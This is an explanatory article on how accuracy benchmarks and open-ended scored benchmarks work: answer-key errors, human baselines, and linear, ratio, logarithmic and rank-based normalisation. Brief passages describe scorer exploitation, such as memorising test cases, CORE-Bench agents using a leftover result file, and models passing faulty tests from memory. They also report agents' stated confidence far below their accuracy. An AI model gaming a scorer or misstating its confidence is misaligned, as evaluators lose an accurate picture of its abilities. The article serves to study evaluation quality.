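# Open-ended scored benchmarks, accuracy benchmarks and the meaning of "better than experts"

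## How do accuracy benchmarks and open-ended scored benchmarks work?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a fixed way of marking them, that researchers use to compare AI systems with one another and with people. Many are *accuracy benchmarks*, in which every question has a right answer and the result is the percentage of questions a system gets right. An *open-ended scored benchmark* consists of tasks that have better and worse solutions but no right answer that anyone could write down, such as making a program run faster, packing shapes more closely into a box or shortening a delivery round. Each solution is given a number for its quality, and usually nobody knows the best possible number.

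Experts usually write the answers to an accuracy benchmark, so the best a system can do is agree with them on every question. On an open-ended scored benchmark, experts submit their own solutions, and a system can submit a better one.

### Marking answers against a key

An accuracy benchmark consists of items, each a question whose answer the designers fixed beforehand. For example, an item might be "What is the remainder when 7 to the power of 100 is divided by 13?", with 9 in the answer key. The system answers without seeing the key, and a marking program compares its answer with the key. This is trivial for numbers, but if the answer is a chemical name or a sentence, the designers also have to decide which wordings count as the same answer, and sometimes a person or a second AI model has to apply that rule. Every item is marked right or wrong, so a system that gets 150 out of 200 right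 scores 75 percent.

An accuracy benchmark scores an answer only on whether it matches the key. If the correct answer is 9, a careful derivation and a lucky guess earn the same credit, while 8 and 8,000 are equally wrong. Scores also cannot exceed 100 percent, so once the strongest systems all score near that limit, the benchmark no longer separates them. Researchers call this saturation. *FrontierCS* (Mang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced an open-ended benchmark of the same name, reports that several sets of school-level mathematics problems were saturated by December 2025.

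The answer key is assumed to be correct, although items do contain mistakes. When a system's answer differs from the key, the marking program counts an error, and it cannot detect cases where the system was right and the key wrong. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. It belongs to a collection of very hard mathematics problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. In June 2026 Epoch AI released an update that addressed errors in 42 percent of the problems in that collection.

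### Scoring how good a solution is

An example of the other design could involve a small delivery firm with several hundred parcels a day and a dozen bicycle couriers. A program assigns the parcels to couriers and orders each courier's stops. The task is to improve this program so that the couriers ride fewer kilometres in total.

The firm's current program works but plans poor routes, which total 120 km. This program is the *starting solution*, which the system receives and has to improve. A valid solution must deliver every parcel to its address, load no courier beyond the bicycle's capacity, and start and end every route at the depot. A planner that leaves out a remote street gets no credit, however short its routes are. The *scorer* is a program that runs the submitted planner on a day's parcels, checks these rules and adds up the distance. It returns the *raw score* in the task's own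 units. Here the units are kilometres, and fewer is better.

An expert in route planning has also worked on the program, and her version, the *reference solution*, needs 100 km. The system's version needs 95 km. Nobody knows the shortest possible plan.

For a single van with 100 to 200 stops, a computer can find the optimal route. *Constrained Local Search for Last-Mile Routing* (Cook, Held and Helsgaun, 2021) demonstrated this on 1,107 real delivery routes, at an average of 142 seconds each. If the firm had a proven optimum, it could compare every plan with that and would hardly need the expert's plan for comparison. But splitting the parcels among a dozen couriers under load limits makes the problem much harder, and for several hundred stops a computer often cannot find the shortest plan.

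Designers must also choose which parcels to test on. If the system can run the scorer on the same day's parcels as often as it likes, it may produce a planner that works well only for that day. In the extreme case, the planner contains a finished route for the third of March. Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Where Autonomy Belongs* that an automated program search with access to the fixed test cases can fit them instead of the task, in which case the official score overstates how well the program does on new ones. Designers therefore keep back other days' parcels as a *held-out test*, which the system can neither see nor query while it works. Memorising the test day is one way of *exploiting the scorer*, which means raising the score without doing what the task was meant to require.

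The 95 km result also depends on the *budget* of the run, which is the time, computing power, money and number of attempts that the system may use. If the system made twenty separate attempts and the firm kept only the shortest plan, the result is a *best-of-k* figure with k equal to 20. The expert may have handed in one program after one afternoon. In any case, her program is one solution by one person, whereas a *human baseline* requires measuring how several people do on the task under stated conditions.

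### Why a reference solution is not an answer key

The expert's 100 km and the 9 in the answer key both come from people who know their subject, but only the 9 is used to mark answers. The scorer measures the length of each plan separately, in kilometres, without comparing the routes. The system's 95 km is compared with the expert's 100 km only afterwards, so the system's plan can differ from the expert's at every stop without being penalised. An error in the answer key produces wrong marks, whereas a poor plan from the expert leaves the system's 95 km unchanged and only makes the expert easier to beat.

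Strong human solutions can stand for years and still not be the best possible. University of Waterloo's *World TSP* lists records for one enormous travelling salesman problem, the task of finding the shortest round trip through a given set of places, in this case 1,904,711 towns and research stations around the world. In October 2011 the shortest tour on record measured 7,515,778,188 metres. By October 2025 the record was 7,515,755,912 metres, after Yuichi Nagata had cut the previous one by 44 metres. If the 2011 tour had been used as an answer key, every improvement since would have been marked wrong. Nagata's tour is the *best known result*, meaning the shortest anyone has found so far. A *bound* is a limit that no valid solution can pass, and a 2007 computation established that every tour must measure at least 7,512,218,268 metres. Nagata's tour is therefore at most about 3,500 km, or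 0.047 percent, longer than the optimum, and a shorter tour may or may not exist.

Designers can still treat an expert's route as the answer key, as Amazon did in a research competition with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Contestants had to reproduce the order in which experienced van drivers had made their stops. Lower scores were better, and a sequence identical to the driver's scored 0 (Amazon, 2021), so no program could beat a driver on that scale. Cook and his co-authors, whose entry won the top prize, also computed the quickest possible routes for their 1,107 test cases. These took 10,853 seconds of travel on average, against 12,250 for the drivers, but scored 0.070 on the competition's scale. The organisers had a sensible reason for using the drivers' routes, since drivers know about parking and awkward streets, which the travel times leave out.

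### FrontierCS, a benchmark without known optima

FrontierCS, released in December 2025, applies the open-ended design across computer science. Its first version has 156 problems. Experts at the level of a world programming final adapted 107 algorithmic problems, mostly from contests. Doctoral students wrote the other 49, which are research problems based on their own unsolved questions in fields such as databases, operating systems and security. Variants with different limits or goals count separately.

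Mang and colleagues included only problems for which nobody can in practice compute the best solution to every case. A program must be able to check whether any submission is valid and score it, and a generator must be able to supply new test cases. Each problem comes with a reference solution by a human expert. Each submission is a program, which the scorer runs under time and memory limits.

One of the tasks is to pack polyominoes, shapes made of unit squares like the pieces in Tetris, into as small a rectangle as possible. The scorer runs the submitted program, rejects any packing in which pieces overlap or stick out of the rectangle, and computes the density, the share of the rectangle that the pieces cover. In the published example, the expert's packing had a density of 87 percent, and the packing by GPT-5, an OpenAI model, had a density of 47 percent. Neither packing is optimal, but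 both are valid, so a test that checked only validity would have given them the same score.

The tasks are open-ended, with no universally correct solutions, so the designers could not report accuracy. They instead converted each raw score to a *normalised score* from 0 to 100, which allows comparison between tasks measured in different units. A trivial solution gets 0 and, on most problems, the expert's solution gets 100. Scores are usually capped at 100, even for a submission that beats the expert's. One exception is the problem of packing squares into a larger square, where the best human result gets 95 to leave room for improvement.

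At publication, models scored far below human experts. On the algorithmic problems, the experts averaged 95.41, while the best model, Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro, averaged 29.37 with one attempt per problem. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 came second with 14.95, but it led on the research problems with 29.40. Taking the best of five attempts raised Gemini's algorithmic average to 52.06. Many of the low-scoring programs still worked. Gemini beat the trivial solution on 65 percent of the algorithmic problems at the first attempt.

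It is harder to say how much of the gap came from a difference in skill. The models had to write each program in one go, without running it, seeing test results or using any tools. A little advice could also raise their scores a lot. On the polyomino problem, GPT-5 usually chose a clumsy way of storing the packing, and its valid programs scored between 20 and 70. When the researchers added an instruction to keep the rectangle as a two-dimensional array, nearly 80 percent of its attempts scored between 80 and 85.

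More importantly, reviewers accepted an algorithmic problem only if the expert's solution was significantly stronger than the best model's, so the wide gap on that track is partly due to how the problems were selected. The result shows that experts could find many problems on which the models of late 2025 did badly, but it is a poor estimate of how experts and models would compare on problems that weren't selected for that gap.

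The models are old by now, but a later edition of *FrontierCS*, expanded to 240 problems, again reported frontier models far behind human experts. *FrontierCS 2* (Mang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) still placed AI agents below the top human experts on the original benchmark. Ai and colleagues report a new best result on 30 of its problems, for a search system that could submit fifty proposals per problem and have each one scored. That result isn't directly comparable with the December 2025 scores, which came from a single blind attempt per problem.

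### Mixed forms

Many benchmarks combine parts of both designs. SWE-bench, for example, is a collection of real faults in software projects. Each fault can be repaired in any number of ways, so no answer key could list them all. Instead, the benchmark runs tests on the repaired program, and the repair passes or fails. The score is still the percentage of items right, with a maximum of 100, so SWE-bench is an accuracy benchmark that uses tests in place of an answer key.

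A benchmark can mark answers right or wrong even when nobody knows the correct answer. The Open Problems set in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* series contains research mathematics problems that professional mathematicians had tried and failed to solve. The set had no answer key at release, but Epoch AI included only problems for which a program can check whether a proposed solution is valid.

Some FrontierCS problems have a known correct answer. In one, the system must find a hidden ordering of 1,000 numbers by making guesses, and it learns only how many positions each guess has right. A wrong final answer scores zero, while the score for a correct one depends on the number of guesses used. A naive method uses roughly 10,000 guesses and the expert's uses roughly 6,000. The problem therefore combines an accuracy test of the final answer with an open-ended score for the number of guesses.

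Designers can also measure quality on a continuous scale and count results above a threshold as successes, so the score depends on where they set the threshold. *GSO* (Shetty, Jain and colleagues, 2025) contains 102 tasks in which an AI agent has to make existing software run faster. The agent starts from the code as it was before a human developer optimised it. A task counts as a success if the agent's code still gives correct results and reaches at least 95 percent of the speed of the developer's version. At publication in May 2025, every model tested succeeded on fewer than 5 percent of tasks. Without the speed requirement, Claude 4.0 succeeded on 70 percent.

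Raising the threshold to just above the developer's speed turns the figure into a *win rate*, the share of tasks on which a system scores above the reference solution. A benchmark can also report results without a threshold. *PerfAgent* (2026), which describes a system for optimising code, uses GSO's tasks but reports the size of the agent's speed-up relative to the human expert's, so its figure keeps rising after the agent has overtaken the expert. GSO's headline figure, by contrast, counts code that runs twice as fast as the developer's the same as code that falls 5 percent short of the developer's speed.

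## What does a score near 100 percent show on an accuracy benchmark?

If some answers in the key are wrong, a solver that gets every question right will score less than 100 percent, and a system that makes mistakes can score higher.

### Wrong keys lower the ceiling

Suppose a test has 200 questions and its answer key is wrong on 10 of them. A flawless solver matches the key on the other 190 and scores 95 percent. A system that scores 97 percent matches the key on 194 questions, so it must have given the key's wrong answer to at least four of them. A system that scores 100 percent ranks above the flawless solver even though it has answered ten questions incorrectly.

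A system that scores 95 percent could have a true accuracy anywhere from 90 to 100 percent. Its true accuracy is 100 percent if it lost points only on the ten questions with wrong keys, but 90 percent if it reproduced all ten errors and missed ten questions whose keys were right, since it then answered only 180 of the 200 questions correctly. When 5 percent of the answer key is wrong, a score can be up to 5 points above or below the true accuracy. That hardly matters when one system scores 40 and another 70, but near the top the margin can be larger than the differences between the leading systems.

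A system can match a wrong answer in the key by making the same mistake as the question's writer, or by guessing when there are few possible answers. It may also have seen the key in its training data, or learned from many labelled examples how the people who wrote the key treat doubtful cases.

### Faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, the collection of software faults, uses tests instead of an answer key, and tests can be wrong too. Three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI released the 500 it kept as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. Progress later slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit to find out whether the slowdown came from the models or the problems.

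The auditors took the 138 problems that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each problem, and another team rechecked every flaw they reported. They found serious faults in 82 of the problems (59.4 percent). In 49 of these, the tests accepted only one way of writing the repair. For example, one test requires a function called `get_annotation`, a name the problem description never mentions, so a correct repair that uses another name fails. In 26 others, the tests checked for things the description didn't specify. One description covers a single fault in a mathematics library, but the tests cover three, because the original developers had fixed three at once.

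The 59.4 percent applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which were ones that a strong model often failed, and faulty tests are likely to be common among those. The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4 percent of the full 500. If correct repairs fail on all 82 and the other problems are sound, a flawless engineer would score about 84 percent, a few points above the best result of 80.9 percent. The ceiling could be lower, because some of the 362 problems that OpenAI did not audit may also have faulty tests. It could also be higher, because a correct repair may happen to use the name that the tests expect.

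Models also seemed to be passing faulty tests from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The tests for one task required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning shows that it knew of the parameter from a later version of the software. The problems come from public code that many AI developers use for training. When OpenAI probed GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, each could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem text for some tasks. A higher score on this benchmark may therefore reflect a better memory of what the original programmers wrote.

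OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. It has since found serious flaws in about 30 percent of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks as well, according to NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws*.

### Errors in FrontierMath

Few people can check FrontierMath's problems, and estimates of its error rate have changed a great deal. After second reviews of a random sample, Epoch AI estimated that about 1 in 20 problems had errors. In *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in 2 percent of problems and allowed for 10 percent to be cautious. In May 2026, its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems.

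The corrected version followed in June, after a human review. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected and 12 removed problems of the original 350, which together make up the 42 percent. If a flawless solver had been marked wrong on all of these problems, it would have scored 58 percent on the old version. Its score may have been higher, since some of the errors may not have affected the answer.

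When Epoch AI argued that less than 70 percent of the benchmark was within reach, it attributed 10 points of the remainder to errors and about 20 to problems too hard for the models of the time. Given the correction, some of those 20 points probably came from faulty problems too.

Models sometimes gave a correct answer and got no credit. The change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records a fault in the program that graded one of the hardest problems, which GPT-5 Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro and three settings of GPT-5.2 had all solved. The statement of one public sample problem contained a mistake, and several models had been giving the right answer to the question as written.

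Correcting the errors in FrontierMath raised scores across the board but left the rankings broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which collects Epoch AI's posts. The faulty version was therefore still somewhat useful for comparing models, but it was a poor measure of how much of the mathematics they could do.

### What "above human" has meant

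When a developer reports that a system is above human level on an accuracy benchmark, they usually mean that its answers matched the answer key more often than those of a sample of people did. The significance of that result depends on who the people were and what resources they had.

GLUE, an early example, is a set of nine English-language tests, which include judging whether a sentence is grammatical and whether one sentence follows from another. In *Human vs. Muppet*, Nangia and Bowman (2019) measured the human score using paid online workers, who got brief instructions and 20 practice examples for each task. Five workers labelled each question in a sample of up to 500 per task, and Nangia and Bowman scored the majority answer, or the average if the answer was a number. The workers scored 87.1 overall, against 83.9 for the best system at the time.

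Nangia and Bowman called their figure a conservative estimate, and there is evidence that people with more expertise would have done better. On the grammar task, where 100 means perfect agreement with the answer key, their workers scored 66.4, while linguistics doctoral students in an earlier study had scored 71.3.

The best system was already ahead of the workers on three tasks. One was to decide whether two questions from the website Quora ask the same thing. The system got 89.6 percent right and the workers 80.4. But the system had trained on 364,000 labelled pairs, while the workers were partly guessing what whoever wrote the answer key had meant, because Nangia and Bowman found it hard to write short instructions that matched the labels.

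Two further results support this explanation. BERT, a slightly weaker system, led the workers by 8.9 points on all the sampled pairs, but by only 3.1 points on pairs where all five workers agreed. When the researchers trained BERT on just 500 pairs, its score fell to 75.4 percent, below the workers. Its lead depended on training on far more examples of how the key's makers labelled such pairs.

By 2023 the human score had fallen to 23rd on GLUE and 8th on SuperGLUE, its harder successor. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) examined how the human scores were obtained. Systems led on six of SuperGLUE's ten tasks, but on almost all ten, people and systems had not answered the same set of questions. Systems took the full test, while people often answered only a small sample of it.

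On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, people answered a sample of 100 questions, or 3 percent of the test, and scored 89.0. The best of the five leading systems scored 92.4. With a sample this small, the random choice of questions can move a score of 89 by about six points in either direction, so a lead of 3.4 points could easily be due to chance.

Pay and training differed as well. *SuperGLUE* (2019) describes workers who earned an average of $23.75 an hour and had to do at least as well as the median worker in a training round. For one of the reading tasks, however, the human score came from an earlier project that paid $3.60 an hour. Systems beat that score by 4.7 points, and Declerck and colleagues suspect that the low pay is one reason.

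Some answer keys are wrong. In one item, the passage describes shower gel as an acceptable substitute for shampoo, but the key gives "true" for whether it is bad to wash your hair with it. Another item lists "mass of the object" and "the object's mass" as separate answers, and the key marks one true and the other false, so anyone who answers consistently loses a mark. A system can score higher by learning patterns in the labels. In some tests of whether one sentence follows from another, models did surprisingly well without seeing the first sentence, because crowd workers who had to invent contradictions often used negative words.

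Declerck and colleagues concluded that claims of superhuman language understanding weren't adequately grounded, and that without fairer experiments nobody could claim that people were still better either. The systems on those leaderboards were specialised models from 2023 or earlier, so the paper is evidence about how people compared models with humans, not about what current models can do. On SuperGLUE, "above human" meant that a system had matched the answer key more often than certain paid workers had, usually on a different set of questions.

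### Keys taken from facts about the data

When the answer key is an expert's opinion, a system that disagrees with the expert loses the mark even if it is right. But a key can also come from a fact established separately. For example, a laboratory may have identified a patient's virus with a PCR test, which detects the genetic material of a particular virus. The benchmark's designers can then give the system other genetic data from the same patient, without the test result, and ask it to name the virus. A system that names the right virus gets the mark even if every expert names the wrong one.

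Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude's bioinformatics research capabilities with BioMysteryBench* (2026) describes a benchmark built this way. It has 99 questions in bioinformatics, the analysis of biological data by computer. In some, the solver has to find the gene that experimenters switched off, or pick out a person's mother and father from a set of genomes. Experts wrote the questions, and each had to submit a worked analysis showing that the data contained evidence for the answer. Confirming a known answer is much easier than finding it from scratch, so the experts could set questions they might not have been able to solve themselves.

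Up to five experts attempted each question. At least one expert solved 76 questions. Anthropic checked the rest, removed 4 as broken and kept 23. Its Claude models then attempted every question five times. They had standard software and access to public databases, and could choose their methods. Anthropic marked only the final answers. The table's figures for Opus 4.6 come from Anthropic, and those for the other two models come from The Decoder's *Anthropic's new benchmark claims Claude can match human experts in bioinformatics*.

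| Model | 76 questions that at least one expert solved | 23 questions that no expert solved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 82.6% | 29.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.4% | 23.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 36.8% | 5.2% |

The experts scored zero on the 23 questions because Anthropic put a question in that group only if all of them had missed it. Any correct answer from a model therefore beats the panel, though a different panel of five might have solved a few of these questions too. Anthropic put a question in the group of 76 if at least one of up to five experts had solved it, so a typical expert working alone might score well below 100 percent. Mythos Preview's 82.6 percent therefore does not mean that it did worse than a typical expert.

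It also matters whether a model can repeat its successes. Anthropic had Mythos Preview analyse this, and its staff thought the analysis was sound. Of the 76 questions, Opus 4.6 solved 86 percent of those it solved at all in at least four of its five attempts. Among the 23 questions that the experts could not solve, that share fell to 44 percent, and it solved another 44 percent only once or twice. For the smaller Sonnet 4.6, the share solved at least four times fell from 75 to 22 percent.

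Opus 4.6's percentages on the 23 questions correspond to nine questions solved at least once. It solved four of these in at least four of five attempts, one in three attempts, and four in only one or two. The four it solved most often are the best evidence that the model could do something the panel couldn't, because lucky guesses are rarely right four times in five, although a model that always falls back on the same common answer could also be right that often. A single success in five attempts is much weaker evidence, particularly if only a few answers are plausible.

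The highest achievable score on the 23 questions is unknown. The authors' analyses confirm that the evidence is in the data, but someone who starts without the answer may have no way of finding it. Anthropic accepts that it cannot tell whether the questions nobody has solved are impossible or only very hard. It also points to CompBioBench, a similar benchmark from the drug companies Genentech and Roche, on which Opus 4.6 scored 81 percent. That score supports the claim that the model is good at this kind of work, but it doesn't compare the model with experts.

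### What remains to measure after saturation

Designers often replace a saturated benchmark with a harder one. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues tried to find out what researchers could still learn from a saturated benchmark. They used CORE-Bench, which tests whether an AI agent can reproduce the results of published research. The agent receives a paper's code and data, gets the code to run and reports a result. In one example from *CORE-Bench* (2024), the agent has to report the accuracy of a neural network after a certain stage of training. In the Hard version, the agent has to work out how to run the code using little more than the researchers' readme file.

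In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), GPT-5 scored 26.7 percent on the Hard version's 45 papers. Nicholas Carlini's later entry, which used Anthropic's Claude Code, scored close to 100 percent after he corrected a few grading errors by hand. Nadgir and colleagues then reviewed the agents' logs and found errors in 15 tasks and shortcuts in 20, such as a file left over from an earlier run that contained the result. Weaker agents had seldom got far enough to encounter either problem.

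They repaired or dropped the faulty tasks and added ten new ones, for a total of 39. The benchmark was still saturated, with the best agent solving all 39 tasks and several others solving 38, or 97.4 percent. With so few tasks, an agent that solves 38 could have a true success rate anywhere from 87 to 99.5 percent, so accuracy could no longer separate the leading agents. The best agents also scored at or near 100 percent on 19 tasks drawn mostly from other fields, such as physics and engineering, which suggests that the high scores didn't depend on the original choice of subjects.

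Other measurements did separate them. GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 at its high setting both solved 38 tasks, but GPT-5.3-Codex cost roughly 60 percent less. Nadgir and colleagues also ran five agents another five times each and asked them how confident they were in their answers. The agents were right 93 percent of the time, but their average stated confidence was 32.1 percent. Their confidence also predicted which answers were wrong no better than chance, so it wouldn't help a user decide which results to check.

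The scaffold, which is the software around the model, also made a large difference. It supplies tools and passes information between them and the model. GPT-5.4 at its medium setting scored 94.9 percent with OpenAI's Codex CLI scaffold but 51.3 percent with CORE-Agent, the scaffold that came with the benchmark. Opus 4.6, however, solved all 39 tasks with CORE-Agent. GPT-5 scored 26.7 percent with CORE-Agent in 2025 and 84.6 percent with Codex CLI on the corrected tasks. The two sets of tasks differ, but some of the apparent progress since 2025 probably came from better scaffolds.

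Nadgir and colleagues also measured how much an agent helps a person. Five of the researchers tried to reproduce results from 20 papers, in 25 sessions with an agent and 25 without. Working without the agent took 2.11 times as long. The true difference may be larger, because five of the unassisted sessions hit the three-hour limit and none of the assisted ones did. In 19 of the 25 assisted sessions, the agent needed no help after setup. But the experiment was small, and the participants were co-authors of the paper. They had no independently verified results to check their reproductions against, so the experiment is better evidence about speed than about correctness.

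## How is a raw score normalised, and what does a score above 1 mean?

In the courier example, the system's routes measured 95 km and the expert's 100 km. Designers can normalise such raw scores with several formulas, most of which give the reference solution a score of 1 or 100. Depending on the formula, 95 km becomes 1.05, 1.25 or 2.2.

### Linear scores

A linear score measures how far a solution has moved from the starting solution towards the reference solution. If s is the system's raw score, the normalised score is

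(s − start) / (reference − start)

The starting solution gets 0 and the reference solution gets 1. Here the starting solution is the firm's old planner, which needed 120 km. The reference solution needed 100 km and the system needed 95 km, so the system scores (95 − 120) / (100 − 120) = −25 / −20 = 1.25. The minus signs cancel, so the formula works whether low or high raw scores are better.

The 1.25 means that the system cut 25 km from the old routes and the expert cut 20. It does not mean that the system is 25 percent better than the expert. A plan 25 percent shorter than hers would measure 75 km, and the system's plan is only 5 percent shorter. The same score can also be written as

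1 + (5 km saved beyond the expert's plan) / (20 km saved by the expert)

so the part above 1 depends on how much the expert had improved on the old planner. If the old planner had needed 200 km, the expert would have saved 100 km and the system 105, for a score of 1.05. If it had needed only 102 km, they would have saved 2 and 7 km, and the score would be 3.5. The routes of the expert and the system are the same in all three cases. Only the program they replaced is different.

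A poor starting solution also raises the scores of systems that fall short of the expert. A 110 km plan scores 0.5 if the old planner's routes totalled 120 km and 0.9 if they totalled 200 km. If they totalled 102 km, the 110 km plan scores −4, because it is longer than the old plan.

*MLRC-Bench* (Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, 2025) used the linear formula, as did RE-Bench, an earlier set of AI research tasks. It took seven machine-learning research competitions, gave 0 to the baseline method and 100 to the top human entry, and kept the best of eight attempts by each agent. The scores ranged from −94.7 to 47.5. The best agent averaged 9.3, so it closed about a tenth of the gap between the baseline and the top human. The models are from 2024 and early 2025, so these scores can't be used to judge current systems.

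The −94.7 came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet on machine unlearning, in which a trained model has to forget part of its training data. Its method scored almost as far below the baseline as the best human entry scored above it. Linear scores have no lower limit, and this one result pulled the model's average down to −5.2, although the model had the best or joint best score on four of the seven tasks. Its highest score, 39.9, was on a task where agents had to recover trigger phrases hidden in a language model. Zhang and colleagues point out that the baseline there was hardly better than random guessing, which made it easier to beat.

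They also report each result as an absolute improvement over the baseline. Stanford AIMS Lab's *MLRC-Bench* page, which shows results by task, describes its figures as either absolute improvements or improvements relative to the top human solution. In the courier example, the absolute improvement is 25 km and the relative improvement is 1.25.

An agent's best task on one scale may not be its best on the other. Suppose that on one task the baseline gets 40 percent of predictions right, the top human entry 42 and the agent 41. On another, the baseline gets 5 percent, the top human entry 85 and the agent 25. The agent gained 1 percentage point on the first task and 20 on the second, but on a scale where the baseline is 0 and the top human entry is 1, it scores 0.5 on the first and 0.25 on the second. An "improvement of 0.2" could mean 20 percentage points or a fifth of the way from the baseline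 to the top human entry, so the figure is of little use without its scale.

### Ratios

A ratio compares the system with the reference solution and ignores the starting solution. When lower is better, the ratio is the reference's raw score divided by the system's, so the courier system scores 100/95, or about 1.05. When higher is better, the system's raw score is divided by the reference's. For running times the ratio is a speed-up, and code that takes half as long as the expert's scores 2.

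*VISTA* (2026) describes a system for playing interactive games. For its results on a collection called AI GameStore, it divides the system's raw score in each game by the published human median, so that median human performance corresponds to 100.

A ratio makes sense only if zero on the raw scale means none of the thing being measured, as it does for kilometres and seconds. If a game gives every player 1,000 points at the start, a system that finishes with 1,100 has a ratio of about 1.05 to a person who finishes with 1,050, although the system earned twice as many points during play.

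How far a score can rise above 1 also varies from task to task. If the shortest possible courier plan is 94 km, a perfect planner would get a ratio of only 1.06, so 1.05 is close to the maximum. On the linear scale, with a starting point of 120 km, the same planner would score 1.30. On a task where the expert's code is slow, a system might reach a speed-up of 10 with a simple change. A higher score can therefore come from a task with more room for improvement rather than from a better system.

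### Logarithmic scores

On a linear scale, shortening the routes from 120 to 115 km earns as much credit as shortening them from 100 to 95 km. The first improvement may take only an afternoon, while the second produces a plan that is better than an expert's and close to the shortest possible. Some designers prefer a scale that gives more credit for each kilometre as a solution approaches the optimum.

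Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues (2026), in *AIRS-Bench*, use such a scale for 20 tasks from published machine-learning papers. An agent gets a dataset and 24 hours on one graphics processor, and has to write code that trains a model. The scorer then compares the model's predictions with answers the agent hasn't seen. To normalise the result, they first transform the raw score:

φ(s) = −log10 |s − optimum|

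The value of φ rises by 1 each time the distance to the optimum shrinks to a tenth. Raising accuracy from 90 to 99 percent therefore counts as much as raising it from 99 to 99.9. They then put the transformed values into a linear formula:

(φ(s) − φ(worst)) / (φ(published best) − φ(worst))

The worst score any agent obtained in any run gets 0, and the best published result gets 1. A run with no valid submission also gets 0.

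Suppose again that the courier firm's optimum is 94 km, and that the old planner's 120 km is the worst score. The old planner's result is then 26 km above the optimum, the expert's 6 km and the system's 1 km. The values of φ are −1.415, −0.778 and 0, so the system scores 1.415/0.637, or about 2.2. The score is this high because the expert's plan has six times as many avoidable kilometres as the system's.

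The table shows how the system's score changes with the starting solution when its routes are fixed at 95 km and the expert's at 100 km.

| Length of the old planner's routes | Linear | Ratio | Logarithmic, with an optimum of 94 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| 102 km | 3.50 | 1.05 | 7.2 |
| 120 km | 1.25 | 1.05 | 2.2 |
| 200 km | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.6 |

The logarithmic score also depends on the optimum. With the 120 km start, the system's score falls to 1.6 if the optimum is 90 km and rises to 3.5 if it is 94.9 km. The score grows without limit as a solution approaches the optimum, and is undefined at the optimum because zero has no logarithm.

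Lupidi and colleagues use the best value the measure allows, such as 100 percent for accuracy or 0 for an error, so they don't have to find the true optimum. If the courier firm used 0 km, its system would score 1.28. But the best allowed value may be unattainable, since test data can contain wrong labels and no forecast of passenger demand will have an error of exactly zero.

The worst score is no more stable, because it depends on which agents the researchers tested. If they add an agent that does worse, the other agents' scores move towards 1, just as the courier system's score does when the old planner needs 200 km. *AIRS-Bench* tested 14 agents, running each at least ten times per task. *AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026) later used the same formula to test a way of predicting which candidate programs are worth running. The best version raised their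 agent's average from 0.684 to 0.729. Those two averages can be compared with each other, but they can be compared with the earlier agents' averages only if the worst scores were the same.

The choice between the logarithmic and the linear formula changes which tasks look easy. Lupidi and colleagues calculated both scores for the same runs. On a task of predicting a property of small molecules, the average over all agents was 0.32 on the logarithmic scale and 0.68 on the linear scale, and the task moved from fifth easiest to easiest. On a web traffic forecasting task, the average rose from 0.07 to 0.37, and the task moved from 16th to 9th. Suppose the worst run has an error of 100 and the best published result has an error of 0.1. A run with an error of 10 scores about 0.90 on the linear scale, since it removes about 90 percent of the difference between those errors. On the logarithmic scale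 it scores 0.33, since getting from 100 to 0.1 takes three tenfold reductions and the run achieves one.

At least one run beat the published result on four of the 20 tasks. On one of them, an agent had to train a model to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The published accuracy was 90.5 percent, and an agent using OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b reached 93.1 percent by combining two language models. The ratio of the two scores is 1.03. If the worst run had scored 50 percent, the linear score would be 1.06 and the logarithmic score 1.19. The raw scores are easier to interpret. The agent's model made 69 mistakes per thousand sentence pairs, and the published one made 95.

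The better formula depends on what the score is for. A logarithmic scale may reflect the difficulty of progress better if improvements get harder near the optimum. But the firm saves money for each kilometre it cuts. With an optimum of 94 km, cutting the routes from 104 to 95 km raises the logarithmic score by as much as cutting them from 95 to 94.1 km, although the first cut saves ten times the distance. The linear score matches the firm's savings more closely, but not perfectly. If any plan under 97 km let the firm use eleven couriers instead of twelve, the kilometre that brought the total below 97 would save far more money than the others.

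### Ranks and medals

A rank measures only how many competitors a solution has beaten. If the courier firm had held a contest and three entries had needed less than 95 km, the system would have come fourth, whether the winner needed 94.9 km or 94.1 km. Ranking doesn't require anyone to choose a starting solution or guess the optimum.

*MLE-bench* (2024) ranks agents against the human teams in past competitions on Kaggle, a website where teams compete to build the most accurate predictive model. The competitions measure accuracy in different ways, so their raw scores are hard to combine. The benchmark instead compares the agent's score with each competition's leaderboard and awards a bronze, silver or gold medal by Kaggle's thresholds, which depend on the number of teams. The main result is the percentage of attempts that earn any medal. *Praxist* (2026) still reports its research agent's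 results this way, across all 75 competitions.

A rank depends on who entered and how close their scores were. If 300 teams started from the same published method and finished with nearly equal scores, a tiny improvement could lift an agent past all of them. An agent already in first place could halve its error without changing its rank.

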